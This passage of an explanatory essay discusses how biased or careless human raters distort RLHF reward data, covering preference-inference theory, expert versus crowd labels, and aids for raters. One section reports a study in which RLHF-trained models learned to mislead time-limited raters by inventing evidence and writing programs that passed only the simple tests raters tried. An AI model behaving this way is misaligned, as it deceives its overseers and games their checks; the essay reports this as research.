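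Ratings can't show which preferences are mistakes. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), answer length was the feature most strongly associated with high ratings, and the study's survey of people's priorities hadn't asked about it. Readers may want the extra detail, or they may take length as a sign of quality.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not help, because an explanation given afterwards seems to be weak evidence that the choice was right. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and told them it was their choice. They missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. This doesn't show that their first choices were wrong.

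Random errors make a reward model's scores less informative without favouring either answer. When Wu swapped labels at random, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved at 16 percent wrong labels for a small reward model and at 33 percent for a larger one. The usual check, accuracy in predicting raters' choices, barely detects this loss. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of labels were wrong.

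### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The aspirin shopper's purchases fit many combinations of taste and error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this result. They model a person as a reward function, R, which describes what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner fits, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever R is. More observation wouldn't help, since the proof assumes that the researcher already knows what the person would do in every situation.

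Researchers often deal with such problems by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- She wants nothing, and acts as she does anyway.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always picks the worst option.

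Each requires only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A sensible explanation also has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than these. Reversing both the preferences and the planner in a sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite.

The proof assumes a programming language that can express these steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases take a lot of information to describe, but this is only a conjecture. Even without that conjecture, researchers can't use simplicity to tell a preference from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which no amount of observation can supply. The assumption that pharmacists know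 what aspirin is worth seems to be one of these.

### Modelling the bias or learning it

One option is to assume a particular bias. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers people's preferences, false beliefs and impatience together. In one example, a simulated person sets out for a meal three times and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard method infers that he prefers doughnuts. The program allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience, so a nearby doughnut can tempt someone who set out for the café. It estimates a 59 percent probability that he prefers the café.

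Evans and colleagues showed similar journeys to 120 people, who also thought temptation was the most plausible explanation. This shows only that people share the program's assumption. The program treats the doughnut as a lapse because its formula ranks plans above cravings, and that ranking is disputed.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, thinking it will take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. He underestimated the work, but a program that accounts only for impatience might infer that he enjoys writing through the night.

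Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn how simulated people plan. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they still had to assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and either that she is nearly rational or that the researcher knows what she wants in some of the tasks. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the losses from the network's inaccuracy were much larger than this gain.

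A correctly modelled error can help reveal a person's preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two prizes she prefers, so her path doesn't show which one she wants. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize she wants, which reveals her preference.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this approach to RLHF by varying how rational it assumes the rater to be from one response to another. Earlier methods used a single value or varied it with the difficulty of the task. In the Bradley–Terry formula, lower rationality makes a label weaker evidence. But as long as the assumed rationality stays positive, lowering it can't turn a majority for the wrong answer into a preference for the right one.

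Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when a bias can be detected. Suppose an option works half the time, but someone mistakes 40 percent of its failures for successes. She behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option works 70 percent of the time, and no method that uses only her actions can do better than guessing which she is. A researcher who can intervene may do better. If people ignore failures because they are already confident in an option, the researcher can make it fail repeatedly, and a biased person will keep choosing it after an unbiased one would have given up. The method doesn't reliably detect a fixed bias, and the results come from theorems and simulations, not experiments on people.

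### Using experts as the benchmark

The economists' methods offer other sources of evidence. The closest counterpart of the pharmacist study would have experts and ordinary raters judge the same pairs of answers. If a share S of ordinary raters and a share E of experts choose A, the ordinary raters' bias towards A would be

ln(S/(1 − S)) − ln(E/(1 − E)).

This formula is an extrapolation from the painkiller study, not an established way to correct AI training data. But the preprint *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares expert and crowd-worker labels on 10,461 pairs of answers from six AI models, with two experts and two crowd workers labelling each pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, the groups gave different labels 23.6 percent of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. These pairs were probably easier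 than the rest, so the groups may disagree more overall.

The differences don't show who was right. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1 percent of all pairs, which makes them a much less convincing benchmark than the pharmacists. Even if they had agreed, they could have shared an error, as the Canadian financial advisers did.

How much raters agree depends on the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which concerns hate speech on TikTok, one expert agreed with the majority of crowd workers on 88.3 percent of 120 items. In contrast, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes experts' disagreements to different clinical philosophies, which averaging their scores can't resolve.

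A developer who treats the gap between experts and other raters as bias has to assume that both groups value the same things in an answer. A doctor may prefer a two-line answer about a drug because she already knows the background. A patient with the same question may need that background explained, so training on her labels would make the chatbot worse for him. The assumption is easier to defend for the pharmacists, who were buying medicine for themselves, than for expert raters, who usually judge answers that someone else will use.

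Carelessness can also look like bias. Suppose 90 percent of experts choose A. Crowd workers would do the same if they paid attention, but half of them click at random, so only 70 percent choose A. The formula then gives a bias of 1.35 points against A, although nobody has a mistaken belief about it. Checking how consistently people rate the same pair twice would help to distinguish carelessness from bias.

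A developer could use experts only for questions of fact and leave the rest to users. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) makes a related distinction between "objective" preferences, which are uncontroversial, and "subjective" ones, which people might dispute. But this is not quite the same as the distinction between fact and taste, because people can agree on a false belief.

### Why averages can hide the difference

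Jha found that experts and crowd workers often disagreed about individual answers but ranked the six AI models in the same order. Their disagreements largely cancelled out, as car buyers' mistakes about fuel costs can. Switching groups typically changed a model's share of wins by about 2 percentage points, which could reorder models with similar shares. Jha estimates that if ten models were spread over the same range, switching groups would change their ranking with a probability of 86 percent.

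Jha suggests that the cancellation may not protect a reward model, because it learns from individual comparisons, but he did not train reward models to test this. He also had three AI models judge the same answers, and all three agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who checks an AI judge only against crowd workers could therefore overestimate how well it agrees with experts.

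Averages can hide differences in taste as well as mistakes. If 60 percent of well-informed users prefer a short answer and 40 percent prefer a long one, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the short answer 0.4 points higher. It would give the same scores if every user slightly preferred the short one. But in the first case, a chatbot that always gives short answers disappoints two users in five. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, training on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors applies a hidden rule for combining people's preferences, and better information would not make that rule fair.

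### Testing raters' knowledge and correcting their labels

Developers and researchers often use tests of knowledge or skill to decide whose labels to keep. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for how AI models handle people's emotions, kept 42 raters whose labels matched experts' on more than 70 percent of the items checked. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another project relied on a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with experts. Selecting raters for agreement with experts removes some poor raters, but also people who understand the answers and have different tastes from the experts.

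The soda study suggests an alternative, which is to keep everyone and predict what they would choose if they knew more. Suppose raters take a test on the subject of the answers, with a score K between 0 and 1, and a regression gives

log odds of choosing the longer answer = 2.1 − 2K.

A rater who scores 0.6 chooses the longer answer 71 percent of the time. If experts score 0.95, a fully informed rater would be predicted to choose it 55 percent of the time. The developer would train the reward model on the corrected probability instead of the original label. As in the soda study, the experts' own tastes would not affect the correction directly.

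Applying the soda method to AI labels is only a proposal, and the numbers here are invented. It would also rely on unconfoundedness, which could easily fail. People who know a subject well may choose shorter answers because they don't need the explanation, and the correction would then remove explanations that beginners find useful. The developer could ask raters how much detail they want, but their replies would measure their tastes only roughly.

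The test would also have to cover the relevant mistakes. A high score in biology doesn't show that a rater will notice an invented reference, and nobody can pass a test on facts that experts don't know.

### Helping raters to check an answer

Researchers can also choose at random which raters get more information. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from an AI model's answers. High-quality raters had already labeled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. In the first round, 475 people checked the sentences with ordinary online research and were right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for an AI fact-checker.

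The researchers then focused on 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about, where people did better than it did. They showed different parts of its output to separate groups of about 72 people. Only the combination of search results and selected quotations significantly improved raters' overall accuracy, to 73.3 percent. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 percent with the quotations and 61.5 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

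Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the quotations raised their accuracy to 86 percent when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. So the quotations seem to have worked mainly by correcting mistakes, while the verdict was far from a pure nudge, because it swayed raters whether or not it was right.

The help also became less useful as raters gained practice. In a later round, unaided raters got 82.7 percent of the full set right. On the harder sentences, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. A correction estimated with new raters may therefore be wrong a few weeks later.

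Teaching a general lesson may help less than checking a particular claim. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) randomly gave 749 American adults one of five briefings before they rated true and false claims. Compared with no briefing, the full briefing on misinformation strategies widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant.

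### How much time raters need

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report an influential early experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each computer program. They then compared the first group's judgements with answers chosen by people who had no time limit, and the students' judgements with the results of a full set of software tests.

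RLHF raised raters' approval of the models' output by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the output was hardly more likely to be correct. The raters' error rate rose from 43 to 58 percent in one question-answering test, from 41 to 48 percent in another, and from 31 to 46 percent when they judged programs. Some models had learned to invent evidence, or to write programs that passed the simple tests raters usually tried.

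These were small models by current standards, so the exact figures are out of date. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of time pressure, because every rater had a time limit. A direct test would give randomly chosen raters more time with the same answers. Ordinary labelling can be quick too. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took a median of 47 to 48 seconds to judge each item. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), preference datasets usually leave out raters' workload, breaks and time on task, so developers can't easily check for fatigue afterwards. The paper proposes an audit for such effects.

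### Asking the same rater twice

In a labelling version of the online light bulb experiment, raters would choose between two answers, receive the relevant evidence and choose again. The change in a rater's choice would measure that rater's bias if the evidence were a pure nudge.

Some raters will not make the effort to change their label. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) found that 40 of 51 peer reviewers intended to revise their reviews after reading AI feedback, but only 29 did. Some thought the feedback was unhelpful, and others blamed laziness or lack of time. Likewise, an unchanged label could mean that the rater considered the evidence and kept her view, or that she didn't bother.

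Ratings may also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people judge the same AI answers more harshly as they get used to better ones. A developer would therefore need a control group that rates the answers twice without receiving any evidence.

A developer could test whether the evidence helps by including some pairs with known correct answers and checking whether each rater makes fewer mistakes on them with it. This would adapt the test that Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi used for financial education. It would work for arithmetic or checkable facts, but not for advice about whether to take a job, where the right answer depends on what the person wants and what happens next.
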